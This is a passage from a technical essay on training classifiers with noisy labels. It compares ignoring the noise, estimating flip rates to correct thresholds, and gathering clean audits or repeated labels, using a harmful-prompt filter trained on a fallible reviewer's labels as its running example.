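- Whatever method the company uses, there is some problem with this ε and κ on which its expected excess error is at least ε/2, plus a term proportional to 1/(κ√n).
- Noise-ignorant training has an expected excess error of at most ε, plus a term proportional to √(V/n)/κ, ignoring logarithms. V measures how rich the family of classifiers is, and the family has to contain the best classifier for the noisy labels.

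Ignoring the noise is close to optimal in the sense that the two bounds nearly match. They differ by a factor of two in ε because the lower bound allows for a learner who knows which items have a weak signal and tosses a coin on those. Nobody has that knowledge in practice, but a factor of two is not negligible if ε is 10%.

"Optimal" here means optimal in the worst case over all problems with a given ε and κ. A company that knows something more about its reviewer isn't facing the worst case, and the theorem doesn't imply that it should ignore that knowledge.

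The result is also less comforting when the supervisor is a fixed model that always gives the same prompt the same answer. Every prompt on which that model picks the less likely answer has a signal strength of zero, so ε is the share of such prompts. The upper bound therefore guarantees only that the student will be about as good as its supervisor. Burns and colleagues' student models outperformed their supervisors, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

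### More than two classes

With more than two classes, choosing the most probable class replaces the threshold of one half. Noisy labels preserve this choice when an item's most common noisy label is also its most likely clean label. *Label Noise* takes the top class's lead over each other class, divides the lead after noise by the lead before it, and calls the smallest ratio the item's signal strength. For example, if an item certainly belongs to the second of three classes and its noisy probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the lead shrinks from 1 to 0.3 over the first class and from 1 to 0.5 over the third, so the signal strength is 0.3.

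Suppose there are K classes, and the labeller is wrong on an item with probability q, with the wrong labels spread evenly over the other classes. The noisy probability of class k is then

q/(K − 1) + (1 − qK/(K − 1)) × (clean probability of class k)

This is the same rising straight line for every class as long as q is below (K − 1)/K, so the most probable class stays the most probable. With ten classes, this holds for any q below 90%. For example, a labeller who is wrong 72% of the time gives the right answer 28% of the time and each wrong answer only 8% of the time.

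The paper proves that this even spread is necessary as well as sufficient for the most probable clean class to remain the most probable noisy class, whatever the clean probabilities are. This is consistent with Bakshi and Maity's negative result for three or more classes, since they allow uneven noise. When the features determine every clean label, a weaker condition is enough, namely that the correct class is the most common noisy label on each item.

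A simulation on handwritten digits shows how abrupt the limit is. A small network trained on clean labels classified 99.0% of test digits correctly. With 70% of the training labels replaced by random wrong ones, its accuracy was still 96.6%, and with 85% replaced it was 84.9%. With 90% replaced, accuracy fell to 9.1%.

### Linear classifiers on frozen features

Large networks trained directly on noisy labels tend to memorise the errors, and *Label Noise* acknowledges that specialised methods often beat naive training by a wide margin. To keep the noisy labels away from most of the network, it proposes taking features from a model trained without them, then fitting a linear classifier on those features as if the labels were correct.

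The main test used CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, two sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes with real human labelling errors. The features came from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. The table shows the test accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the noisy labels, the best of four specialised methods from the public leaderboard, and the same linear classifier trained on clean labels.

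| Training labels | Noise-ignorant | Best specialised method | Same classifier, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, first random set | 98.80% | 97.39% | 99.25% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst set (40% wrong) | 95.71% | 96.34% | 99.25% |
| CIFAR-100N | 83.17% | 73.79% | 92.85% |

These results are strong for such a simple method, but they are due largely to DINOv2. With features from an older network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the same procedure scored 62.89% on CIFAR-100N, well below the specialised methods. A fairer comparison keeps the DINOv2 features and changes only the training method. Four noise-robust alternatives scored between 95.47% and 96.66% on the worst CIFAR-10N labels, against 95.71% for ordinary training, and all four did slightly worse than ordinary training on CIFAR-100N. So on good features, ignoring the noise lowered accuracy by at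 most about a point compared with these methods. Compared with training on clean labels, it lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on one dataset and almost 10 on the other.

Freezing the features greatly improves accuracy when the labels are noisy. With a smaller DINOv2 model and the worst CIFAR-10N labels, the linear classifier on frozen features reached 91.1%. Fine-tuning the whole network on the same labels then lowered accuracy to 67.4%, although on clean labels the same step raised it from 96.1% to 98.2%. A company that fine-tunes its entire student on the reviewer's labels is therefore using a different method from the one that produced the good results.

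The kind of noise matters too. When the wrong labels were spread evenly, the linear classifier on DINOv2 features scored 99.1% with half the labels wrong. With artificial noise that depended on the image, the noise-ignorant classifier scored 98.2% at a noise rate of 30%, 93.4% at 40% and 74.7% at 50%.

Later results for the recipe are more mixed. In *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025), an ensemble of simple classifiers on a network's intermediate features reached 83.2% accuracy on data unlike the training data when trained directly on the noisy labels. Removing the suspect labels and using those examples as unlabelled data raised this to 85.2%. This modest gain is evidence that label noise can still do harm when the features are frozen. *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) focuses on small training sets of 5,000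 images, which it describes as the setting where label noise matters most. This agrees with the theory, in which a weak signal is mainly a problem when there are few labels.

### When noisy labels give the right ranking

Some users need a good ranking more than a yes-or-no answer, for instance because their reviewers can read only a fixed number of prompts. The usual measure of a ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Any score that puts prompts in the order of η maximises AUC. So if the noise preserves that order, a student that maximises AUC on noisy labels also maximises it on clean ones.

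Menon and colleagues give a set of conditions under which this works, which they call **boundary-consistent noise**. The two flip rates on an item have to sum to less than 1 and depend only on some score s(x), such that:

1. Items with a higher clean posterior have a higher score.
2. Both flip rates rise, or stay level, as the score approaches the point where η crosses one half, and fall or stay level after it.
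3. The difference ρ₊ − ρ₋ never increases as the score rises.

If the two flip rates are equal, the noisy posterior's distance from one half is (1 − 2ρ) times the clean posterior's distance. Farther from the boundary in either direction, the clean distance grows and the factor 1 − 2ρ doesn't shrink, because the noise doesn't increase. Their product therefore grows too. Since symmetric noise also never moves an item across one half, the order survives.

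When the two error rates are unequal, preserving the order requires the third condition. The earlier reviewer flags every harmful prompt but, among prompts that are probably harmless, also flags 40% of the harmless ones. The difference ρ₊ − ρ₋ therefore jumps from −0.4 to 0 at the boundary, which violates the condition, and the noisy posteriors fall out of order. The order would survive if the reviewer instead missed 40% of the harmful prompts in that group and made no other mistakes, because those errors would only lower noisy posteriors that are already below the boundary.

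There is a regret bound for rankings as well. Let π be the share of prompts that are harmful and π̄ the share that the reviewer marks as harmful. The clean shortfall in AUC is at most the noisy shortfall multiplied by

π̄(1 − π̄) / (π(1 − π)) × 1 / (1 − 2ρmax)

where 2ρmax is now the largest sum of the two flip rates on any item. For the reviewer with rates of 0.3 and 0.05, the multiplier is about 1.7 if 10% of prompts are harmful and about 8.3 if only 1% are. Rare harms make ranking from noisy labels harder, because most of the "harmful" marks are then false alarms.

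In early experiments, Menon and colleagues tested an algorithm called the Isotron, which fits a linear score and any non-decreasing curve from scores to probabilities. It suits boundary-consistent noise because such noise changes the curve but not the order of the examples. In the 2018 paper, they added this noise to the labels of handwritten sixes and sevens. At a noise setting of 0.4, the Isotron classified 99.4% of clean test digits correctly, while two standard linear methods got about 97%. In the 2016 version, which used a different set-up, the Isotron beat a standard method when the noise was very light or heavy, but did slightly worse when about 12% to 16% of the labels were flipped.

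### The error that remains

The most serious objection comes from a paper that also supports ignoring the noise. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, allow both flip rates to vary freely, as long as their sum never exceeds a limit below 1, written ρ in this subsection. They prove that training that ignores the noise has an excess error of at most 3ρ, plus a term that shrinks to zero as the data grows. They also prove that every method has an excess error of at least ρ/16 in the worst case, however many labels it gets.

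The lower bound comes from two worlds with identical labels. Both contain some prompts that are certainly harmful, some that are certainly harmless, and a third group that is ambiguous. With ρ = 0.4:

- In one world the ambiguous prompts have η = 0.625, and the reviewer misses 20% of the harmful ones.
- In the other they have η = 0.375, and the reviewer wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones.

Either way, the reviewer marks exactly half of the ambiguous prompts "harmful". The right answer differs between the two worlds, and no method can distinguish them. The certain prompts don't help, because their flip rates can't be used to infer the flip rates on other prompts. In both worlds, each item's flip rates sum to less than 1, so labels can be informative on every item and still not be enough to determine the more likely answer.

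Im and Grigas conclude that, without further assumptions, correcting for the noise is unnecessary because no correction can improve on the order of the error. People who want to ignore the noise can cite this result, but their critics can cite the paper's other conclusion, that learning the best classifier is impossible without further assumptions or some clean labels.

How reassuring the first conclusion is depends on the constants in its two bounds, which differ by a factor of 48. If the flip rates sum to at most 0.1, the upper bound on the excess error is 30 percentage points and the lower bound is 0.6. Above ρ = 1/3, the upper bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. The result is "optimal" only in the sense that both bounds grow in proportion to ρ.

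A defender of ignoring the noise can reply that real problems are usually much less severe than this. For the reviewer with constant rates of 0.3 and 0.05, a cut-off of one half makes the wrong decision only on prompts with η between 0.5 and about 0.69, and each mistake adds at most 0.38 to the chance of error. If 5% of prompts lie in that range, the total excess error is below 2 points. *Label Noise* offers some evidence that this is typical. It estimates that the noise in the worst CIFAR-10N labels, 40% of which are wrong, changes the most likely class on no more than about 4% of images. The estimate relies on classifiers fitted to clean and noisy labels, and the paper calls it a conjecture.

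I find this reply fairly convincing for photographs, where most images clearly show one thing.

 It is weaker for disguised prompts, where attackers look for exactly the requests that the reviewer will misjudge.

### What the position promises

Ignoring the noise gives the right top answer if the errors on each item are spread evenly across the labels, or if they rarely change which label is most common. It gives the right ranking if the noise preserves order. It does not guarantee correct probabilities. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proves that, for the training objectives it studies, with two classes and class-dependent noise, the trained estimator returns the squeezed noisy posterior, not the clean one.

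An example from *Label Noise* shows how little this position depends on the probabilities. An item has clean probabilities of 0.05, 0.70 and 0.25 for three classes. One kind of noise changes these to 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, and another to 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. The second set is closer to the clean probabilities by a standard distance measure, but the first has slightly higher relative signal strength (0.69 against 0.67) because it better preserves the top class's lead. If the third class were dangerous and the company wanted a person to review any item with at least a 20% chance of belonging to it, the company would miss this item if it used the first set.

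## The case for estimating the noise and correcting the threshold

A company that needs a threshold of 10% or 90% can't ignore the noise, but it may be able to correct for it. If the reviewer's mistakes have a simple enough structure, the company needs only two numbers to recover every threshold.

Under class-dependent noise, one straight line, η̄ = ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)η, covers the whole dataset. Putting t in place of η gives the matching cut-off:

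η > t exactly when η̄ > (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)t + ρ₋

The same formula holds item by item under any noise, but here the right-hand side is the same number for all prompts. For the reviewer who misses 30% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of harmless ones, that number is 0.65t + 0.05.

| Intended threshold on η | Correct cut-off on η̄ | Threshold on η if the company doesn't correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.115 | 0.08 |
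| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.635 | none, since η̄ never exceeds 0.70 |

Skipping the correction does little harm at a threshold of 0.1, which is close to 1/7, the threshold that these flip rates leave unchanged. But a company that skips it at 0.9, blocking only prompts with η̄ above 0.9, will never block anything, including prompts that are certainly harmful.

### Where the correction comes from

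*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) started from a problem in nuclear safeguards. Neutron detectors also respond to gamma rays, and physicists can't collect a pure sample of either. Fission produces both, so up to about half of a "neutron" sample may be something else. The paper therefore describes noise by how contaminated each labelled sample is, rather than by how often labels flip. These two measures can differ widely. If 10% of prompts are harmful, the reviewer above flags only 5% of harmless prompts, yet 39% of the prompts marked "harmful" are harmless.

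Blanchard and colleagues proved that every cut-off on the clean data has a matching cut-off on the noisy data, so both trace out the same ROC curve (detections plotted against false alarms as the cut-off moves). The company can therefore learn the right family of classifiers from the noisy labels, and only has to work out which one to use.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, put the correction into training instead. A loss function assigns a penalty to each prediction, and they modified it so that its average over the random flips equals the loss on the clean label. Write L₊ for the penalty if the prompt is harmful and L₋ for the penalty if it is harmless. With flip rates of 0.3 and 0.05, the modified penalties are:

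- for a prompt marked "harmful", (0.95L₊ − 0.3L₋) / 0.65
- for a prompt marked "harmless", (0.7L₋ − 0.05L₊) / 0.65

A truly harmful prompt gets the first penalty 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time, so the L₋ terms cancel and the average is exactly L₊. A student that minimises a suitable corrected loss estimates η directly, and the company can apply its thresholds without converting them. Natarajan and colleagues also proposed a simpler method that only reweights the two classes, and reported over 88% accuracy on artificial data with 40% of the labels corrupted. Their later paper, *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018), extends the approach to measures for problems with unequal costs or rare classes.

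All this requires knowing the flip rates, as *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) points out about the modified loss. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) gives a complete method, which estimates η̄ from the noisy labels, estimates the flip rates from η̄, and then moves the threshold.

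### Balanced error needs no correction

One threshold is available for free. Balanced error averages the two classes' error rates, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Let c₊ be the share of prompts marked "harmful" that are really harmless, and c₋ the share of prompts marked "harmless" that are really harmful. Menon and colleagues show that

noisy balanced error = (1 − c₊ − c₋) × clean balanced error + (c₊ + c₋)/2

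With 10% harmful prompts and the usual reviewer, c₊ is 0.39 and c₋ is 0.03. A classifier with a balanced error of 10% on clean labels then has an error of 27% on the noisy labels, and one with 20% on clean labels has 33%, so the better classifier still has the lower error.

The best threshold for balanced error is the base rate, which class-dependent noise turns into the noisy base rate, as shown earlier. If 10% of prompts are harmful, the company's cut-off of 0.10 equals the base rate, so the corrected threshold is the share of prompts that the reviewer marks "harmful", 11.5%. The company could calculate that share from its dataset without knowing either flip rate, but it would have to know that the true base rate was 10%.

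When noise depends on the item, thresholding at the noisy base rate can flag the wrong prompts. Suppose half of all prompts have a clean posterior of η = 0.1 and a flip rate of 0.4 for both labels, and the other half have η = 0.3 and no noise. The noisy posteriors are 0.42 and 0.30, and the noisy base rate is 0.36. A threshold of 0.36 on the noisy posteriors flags the first half of the prompts, but thresholding the clean posteriors at the clean base rate of 0.2 would flag the second half.

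### A telescope with one known flip rate

In one case from gamma-ray astronomy, one of the two rates is known from physics. Ground-based telescopes record gamma rays from sources such as supernova remnants, but they also record many other particles, called hadrons. Astronomers usually train classifiers on compute-intensive simulations because nobody can label the real recordings. Pfahler, Bunse and Morik (2021), in *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification*, used each particle's direction as a noisy label. They labeled a particle "gamma" if it came from the region of sky containing a known source, and "hadron" if it came from one of five comparison regions of the same size.

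Hadrons arrive evenly from all directions, so ρ₋, the fraction of them that comes from the source region by chance, is about 1/6. The other rate, ρ₊, is unknown, because gamma rays also arrive from the background. Pfahler and colleagues say that a model can learn the right ranking from the noisy labels, so the threshold is the only difficulty. They considered the usual assumptions for estimating ρ₊ too restrictive for their data.

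Their solution was to choose the cut-off that gives the most statistically significant detection of the source, measured by comparing the "gamma" count in the source region with a fifth of the combined count in the other five. The resulting classifiers matched the state of the art without any simulated labels. If the significance stays below five standard deviations, the labels may be too noisy to learn from. This cut-off is suited to deciding whether the telescope sees a source, but to pick out the particles that are at least 90% likely to be gamma rays, the astronomers would still need ρ₊.

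### Anchor points

The usual way to get both rates from noisy labels alone is to find **anchor points**, which are items whose clean label is certain. If a prompt is certainly harmful, the reviewer marks it "harmless" only by mistake, so its noisy posterior is 1 − ρ₊. If a prompt is certainly harmless, its noisy posterior is ρ₋. Nobody has to identify these prompts in advance. Because η̄ rises with η, they sit at the two ends of its range:

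ρ₊ = 1 − (highest η̄) and ρ₋ = lowest η̄

For the usual reviewer, η̄ runs from 0.05 to 0.70, so the flip rates are 0.05 and 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. The dataset need not contain a perfectly certain prompt, as long as some come arbitrarily close. Blanchard and colleagues call an equivalent condition mutual irreducibility, which means that neither class's distribution is a mixture containing some share of the other's. Two bell curves with equal spread and different centres satisfy it. If the spreads differ, the condition fails in one direction, though the failure shrinks quickly as the centres move apart.

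The model that estimates η̄ has to be flexible. Menon and colleagues warn that a plain logistic regression can output values arbitrarily close to 1 whatever the flip rates are, so its range can't be used to estimate them. They also suggest using the 1st and 99th percentiles of the model's outputs instead of the minimum and maximum, which outliers distort.

They tested the recipe by flipping labels at known rates, 100 times per dataset. With ρ₊ = 0.2 and ρ₋ = 0.4, the error on a spam dataset was 10.8% using estimated rates and 10.3% using the true ones, compared with 6.5% for clean training labels. On handwritten digits, it was 4.06% with estimated rates and 4.05% with true ones. Nearly all the added error on these datasets came from the noise itself, not from misjudging its rate. An earlier draft of the results, which Menon showed in a talk, *Learning from noisy binary labels*, includes two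 datasets where estimation did worse. At the same noise rates, using estimated rates instead of true ones raised the error from 1.2% to 6.8% on thyroid records and from 3.3% to 9.8% on pen-written digits.

These error rates all concern the threshold at one half, which is forgiving. Its correct cut-off depends only on the difference between the two flip rates, so equal errors in both estimates cancel out. For other thresholds they don't. If the estimates exceed the true rates by δ₊ and δ₋, the company that aims for t actually gets a threshold on η of

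t + ((1 − t)δ₋ − tδ₊) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

Low thresholds therefore depend mostly on ρ₋, and high ones on ρ₊. If the company estimates ρ₋ at 0.08 when it is 0.05, its threshold of 0.10 rises to 0.14, and prompts with a 12% chance of being harmful go unread.

### Estimating flip rates from many items at once

The anchor-point method estimates the noise from the model's probability at one extreme item, where models are often unreliable. In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) average over a group of items instead. The transition matrix lists the probability of each noisy label for each clean label. With two classes, it contains only the two flip rates and their complements.

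Selective classification lets a classifier decline to answer on some items. In the one-sided version, the classifier considers a single class and accepts only the items that it can assign to that class with few mistakes. The method has three steps for each class:

1. Split the noisy data in two, and use the first half to train a classifier that separates this noisy label from the rest.
2. On the second half, find the group of accepted items with the highest share of this noisy label, subject to a minimum group size.
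3. Use the shares of the noisy labels in that group as the estimated flip probabilities for the class.

Suppose the accepted group for "harmful" contains 1,000 prompts and the reviewer marked 690 of them "harmful". If nearly all 1,000 really are harmful, then ρ₊ is about 0.31. This estimate works even if the model's probabilities are badly off, as long as the model puts the right prompts in the group.

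For a selection rule fixed in advance, de Juan and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of every entry for the class is at most

C(R + ε) + √(2 log(K/δ) / m)

K is the number of classes and m is the number of accepted items. R is the smallest share of wrong-class items that any group of the required size could contain, and ε is how far the chosen group falls short of the best one. C is 2 divided by the gap between how often the noisy label appears on its own class and on the class most confused with it. For the usual reviewer that gap is 0.70 − 0.05, so C is about 3.1.

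The first term is bias and the second is variance. A smaller group can be purer, which lowers R, but it has fewer items to average over. In plots of the label share against group size, the share first jumps around, then settles on a plateau near the true value, and finally drops as items from other classes enter. The recommended choice is the largest group still on the plateau.

At 95% confidence, the variance term is about 9 percentage points with 1,000 accepted prompts and below 1 point with 100,000. If 2% of the group is really harmless, the bias term is about 6 points. This bias bound is cautious, since with two classes the actual bias would be 0.65 × 2%, or 1.3 points.

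The paper gives two ways to choose the group. The first puts a cut-off on a classifier's score, which requires a good ranking near the top. The second trains a series of classifiers with different penalties for declining to answer, which is slower but requires no ranking. The guarantee for the first method is very loose. Its variance term is still 97 percentage points with 100,000 prompts in the second half and 20,000 accepted. For the second method, the term is about 12 points with 1,000 accepted prompts.

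The experiments used four standard datasets with artificial noise. The table shows the average absolute error over all entries of the matrix.

| Noise and dataset | Anchor points | Score cut-off | Series of classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong, spread evenly: CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| 20% wrong, spread evenly: printed letters | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 45% moved to one other class: CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.015 |
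| 45% moved to one other class: handwritten digits | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| 45% moved to one other class: satellite images | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| A random rate for each class: printed letters | 0.041 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

The digits row is for a neural network, and the letters and satellite rows are for random forests. The new methods usually do better, by a wide margin on the letters. Moving 45% of the labels to one other class is hard for every method, because the correct label then leads by only 10 points and C rises to 20. The older method did best on the satellite images in that setting. In a separate test with 5,000 photographs, the older method's error grew as the number of features rose from 100 to 1,000, while the errors of the new methods stayed about the same.

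A low average error can hide larger errors in individual entries, because most entries of a large matrix are close to zero and easy to estimate. With ten classes, an average error of 0.006 still allows an error of 3 points in the probability that a label is correct. In the earlier example, an error of that size changed a threshold of 0.10 to 0.14. De Juan and colleagues also note that their method may work less well when some classes are rare, as harmful prompts usually are.

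### When no prompt is certain

Both ways of estimating the flip rates from noisy labels alone, anchor points and de Juan and colleagues' groups, need items whose true label is certain or nearly certain. It is not obvious that any prompt is this certain to be harmful. Even a blatant request for malware may come from a security researcher, so there may be no text with η = 1.

Suppose η actually runs from 0.02 to 0.90. The anchor-point method treats the top of the range as 1 and the bottom as 0, so it stretches the scale. A company that aims for a threshold of t gets 0.02 + 0.88t:

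| Intended threshold | Threshold that the correction produces |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 |

More labels would only make the company more confident in the wrong numbers. De Juan and colleagues call this error an unavoidable bias. It is the part of R in their bound that remains however small the accepted group gets.

Without the assumption, the labels still limit the flip rates, which can't exceed the values that anchor points would imply, as in the example of worlds A and B. If η̄ runs from 0.05 to 0.70, ρ₋ is anywhere from 0 to 0.05 and ρ₊ anywhere from 0 to 0.30. The correct cut-off for t = 0.1 then lies between 0.07 and 0.145, and for t = 0.9 between 0.63 and 0.905, which is too wide a range to be of much use.

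Assuming anchor points means picking the noisiest explanation that fits the data. Blanchard and colleagues defend this choice by proving that it is the only rule that works for any two distinct noisy classes, treats them symmetrically, never jumps when the contamination changes slightly, and gives back the same clean classes after a little contamination. The theorem is a good reason to prefer this rule to other general-purpose rules, but it isn't evidence that any particular company's data contain prompts that are certainly harmful.

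### When some prompts are noisier than others

The correction also assumes that the flip rates are the same for every prompt. Suppose two prompts have different flip rates, but each prompt's rate is the same for both labels. The first prompt is plainly worded and has η = 0.15 and a flip rate of 0.05. The second is disguised and has η = 0.05 and a flip rate of 0.3. Their noisy posteriors are 0.185 and 0.32. A company with a threshold of 0.10 should have someone read the first prompt and not the second, but any single cut-off on the noisy posterior that flags the first also flags the second.

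Suppose the company knows the average flip rate is 0.175 and corrects for it. Its cut-offs on η̄ are then 0.24 for t = 0.1 and 0.76 for t = 0.9.

| | Plain prompts (ρ = 0.05) | Disguised prompts (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct cut-off on η̄ for t = 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Threshold on η that the company gets | 0.21 | none: it reads every prompt |
| Correct cut-off on η̄ for t = 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
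| Threshold on η that the company gets | 0.79 | none: it blocks no prompt |

The correction is too strong for plain prompts and too weak for disguised ones.

Anchor points would not produce even this average. If both kinds of prompt include some that are certainly harmful and some that are certainly harmless, the extremes of η̄ are 0.05 and 0.95, and both come from plain prompts. The estimated flip rate is therefore 0.05, the rate on the easiest prompts. The company then blocks prompts whose η̄ exceeds 0.86, which is right for plain prompts but lets through disguised prompts that are certainly harmful, because their η̄ is only 0.70. Averaging over a group doesn't help, because the method selects the group with the highest share of one noisy label, and that group will consist of plain prompts if there are enough of them.

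De Juan and colleagues say, citing earlier studies, that assuming class-dependent noise has worked in practice even where the noise may vary between items. Their own experiments don't test this, since all their artificial noise depends only on the class. If the noise differs between plain and disguised prompts, one remedy is to estimate separate flip rates for each group. This requires a reliable way to tell the groups apart, constant flip rates within each, and anchor points in both. If any of these is missing, the company needs further evidence about individual prompts, such as repeated labels.

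Estimation fails completely for the fixed supervisor described earlier, whose η̄ is 0 or 1 on every prompt. Both estimated flip rates are zero, no matter how often the supervisor is wrong.

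## The case for collecting evidence beyond one noisy label per item

The company could also collect other evidence instead of trying to learn more from the reviewer's labels. Im and Grigas provide a good argument for this by constructing two worlds that no method can tell apart using the labels alone, because the labels are identical in both.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, makes this argument more generally for public policy, where identification problems are often a bigger difficulty than small samples. In the earlier example of worlds A and B, more labels from the same reviewer can't show whether 70% or 83% of type 3 prompts are harmful. But 200 correct labels on those prompts would estimate the harmful share with a standard error of about 3 points, which is usually enough to tell the two worlds apart.

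### Clean audits

The simplest further evidence is a random sample with correct labels. Suppose the company lets a group of prompts through without a person reading them. It then draws 59 of them at random, an expert labels each one correctly, and none is harmful. If 5% or more of the group were harmful, the chance of this result would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, so the company can conclude with 95% confidence that less than 5% of the group is harmful. Ruling out a rate of 10% takes 29 correctly labeled prompts with none harmful, and ruling out 1% takes 299.

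This argument makes no assumption about the reviewer or the student. It works for disguised prompts, and it works when the supervisor is a fixed model, where estimating the noise failed completely. It does need a random sample, correct labels and a group that the company chose before the audit:

- If the expert overlooks 30% of the harmful prompts, 59 clean results only show that the harmful share is below about 7%.
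- If the company audits 20 groups that are each exactly 5% harmful, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. It can't simply keep the group that passed and quote the original confidence level.

Small audits also reject many good groups. A group that is only 1% harmful has a 45% chance of having at least one harmful prompt among the 59 checked. The company can allow one harmful prompt if it checks 93 instead.

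An audit measures a group's average, so it can miss prompts that are above the threshold. If 90% of the group has η = 0.01 and the other 10% has η = 0.3, the average is 3.9%, which is below 5%. But a tenth of the prompts are well above the company's threshold of 0.10, and a person should have read them. The audit shows only that the group's overall error rate is acceptable, not that the company chose the group well.

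### Finding a threshold with clean labels

Clean labels can also locate the threshold itself. If the noise preserves order, the student already ranks the prompts correctly, and the company lacks only the curve that converts its score into a clean posterior. Isotonic regression estimates this curve on the single assumption that it never falls:

1. Get clean labels for a sample of prompts, and sort the prompts by the student's score.
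2. Write 1 for each harmful prompt and 0 for each harmless one. Ten prompts might give 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1.
3. Wherever a value is followed by a lower one, replace both with their average. Keep merging neighbours, weighting by the number of prompts, until the values never fall.

The result is 0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, ½, ½, 1, 1, 1. For a threshold of 0.4, the company would put its cut-off between the scores of the fifth and sixth prompts.

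Ten labels are far too few in practice. Near a threshold of 0.10, an average over 100 clean labels has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and an average over 1,000 has a standard error of about 1 point. The company can use fewer labels by sampling more heavily from scores near the expected cut-off. This does not bias the curve, as long as the company chooses prompts based only on their scores.

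Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, use a guarantee for isotonic regression that Rossellini and colleagues proved in the same year. The average gap between the fitted values and the true frequencies goes to zero as the sample grows, whatever score the company starts from. The guaranteed rate is slow, since halving the gap takes roughly 64 times as many labels. Results with small samples are more encouraging. With 400 correctness labels per dataset, a supervised version of Zollo and colleagues' method had an average calibration error of 5.1 points on language models' answers, compared with 19.7 for the models' token probabilities. (Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, over groups of answers with similar confidence.)

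The guarantee holds even if the noise scrambles the order, but it is then less useful. In the earlier example where the flip rate was half the clean posterior, prompts with η = 0.6 and η = 0.9 got the same score. If the two kinds are equally common, recalibration correctly gives that score a probability of 0.75. A company that blocks at 0.8 would then let all of these prompts through, including the half with η = 0.9 that it should block.

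### Two labels for each item

A cheaper option is to have a second reviewer label the same prompts. Suppose the flips are symmetric and the reviewers' mistakes are independent given the clean label. The two labels then disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability

2ρ(1 − ρ)

If the labels disagree on 32% of prompts, ρ is 0.2. In general, for a disagreement rate d,

ρ = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

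The clean label doesn't appear in this formula, so it makes no difference how common harmful prompts are or whether any prompt is certainly harmful. Worlds A and B are now easy to tell apart, because the two labels never disagree in world A and disagree on 32% of prompts in world B.

The flip rate can also vary between prompts. The company can train a second model to predict, from a prompt's text, whether two reviewers will disagree about it. The model's output estimates 2ρ(x)(1 − ρ(x)), so the company can solve for each prompt's flip rate and use it to set that prompt's cut-off. For the plain and disguised prompts in the previous section, with flip rates of 0.05 and 0.3, the disagreement rates would be 9.5% and 42%. Under symmetric noise, a second independent label therefore recovers all the thresholds that could not be learned from the first label alone.

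### Three labels for general flip rates

Two labels are not enough when the flip rates for harmful and harmless prompts differ. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, prove that recovering the flip rates of an individual item generally takes several labels, and the exact number is three if the labels are independent and share the same flip rates. To show that two can fail, Liu and colleagues give two explanations of the same pair of labels:

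| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean posterior | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| ρ₊ | 0.2 | 0.242 |
| ρ₋ | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| Both labels "harmful" | 46% | 46% |
| Both labels "harmless" | 22% | 22% |
| Exactly one of three labels "harmful" | 18% | 14% |

The last row, which follows from the rates above it, shows how a third label separates the two explanations.

The reason is a matter of counting. There are three unknowns, η, ρ₊ and ρ₋. One label supplies one number, the chance of a "harmful" mark, m₁. A second label adds the chance that both are "harmful", m₂, and a third adds the chance that all three are, m₃. With two classes we can solve for the unknowns directly, because 1 − ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the two roots of

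z² − sz + q = 0

where s = (m₃ − m₁m₂) / (m₂ − m₁²) and q = (m₁m₃ − m₂²) / (m₂ − m₁²).

In the first explanation, m₁ = 0.62, m₂ = 0.46 and m₃ = 0.3608, so s = 1 and q = 0.16. The roots are 0.8 and 0.2. If the flip rates sum to less than 1, the larger root is 1 − ρ₊, so both flip rates are 0.2 and η is (0.62 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.7. For more than two classes, Liu and colleagues use a theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s to show that three labels are still enough.

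The theorem also requires each label to be informative, which for two classes means that the flip rates must not sum to 1. Reviewers who see only the text can't meet this condition on an ambiguous prompt. A locksmith and a burglar may send the same words, so a reviewer is equally likely to mark either one "harmful". A hundred such reviewers would measure η̄ very precisely without revealing how often the sender is a burglar. Repeated labels are therefore most useful when each text has one correct answer, or when the reviewers see something the student doesn't, such as the account's history. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) drops the requirement that labels be informative, but its result requires more labels.

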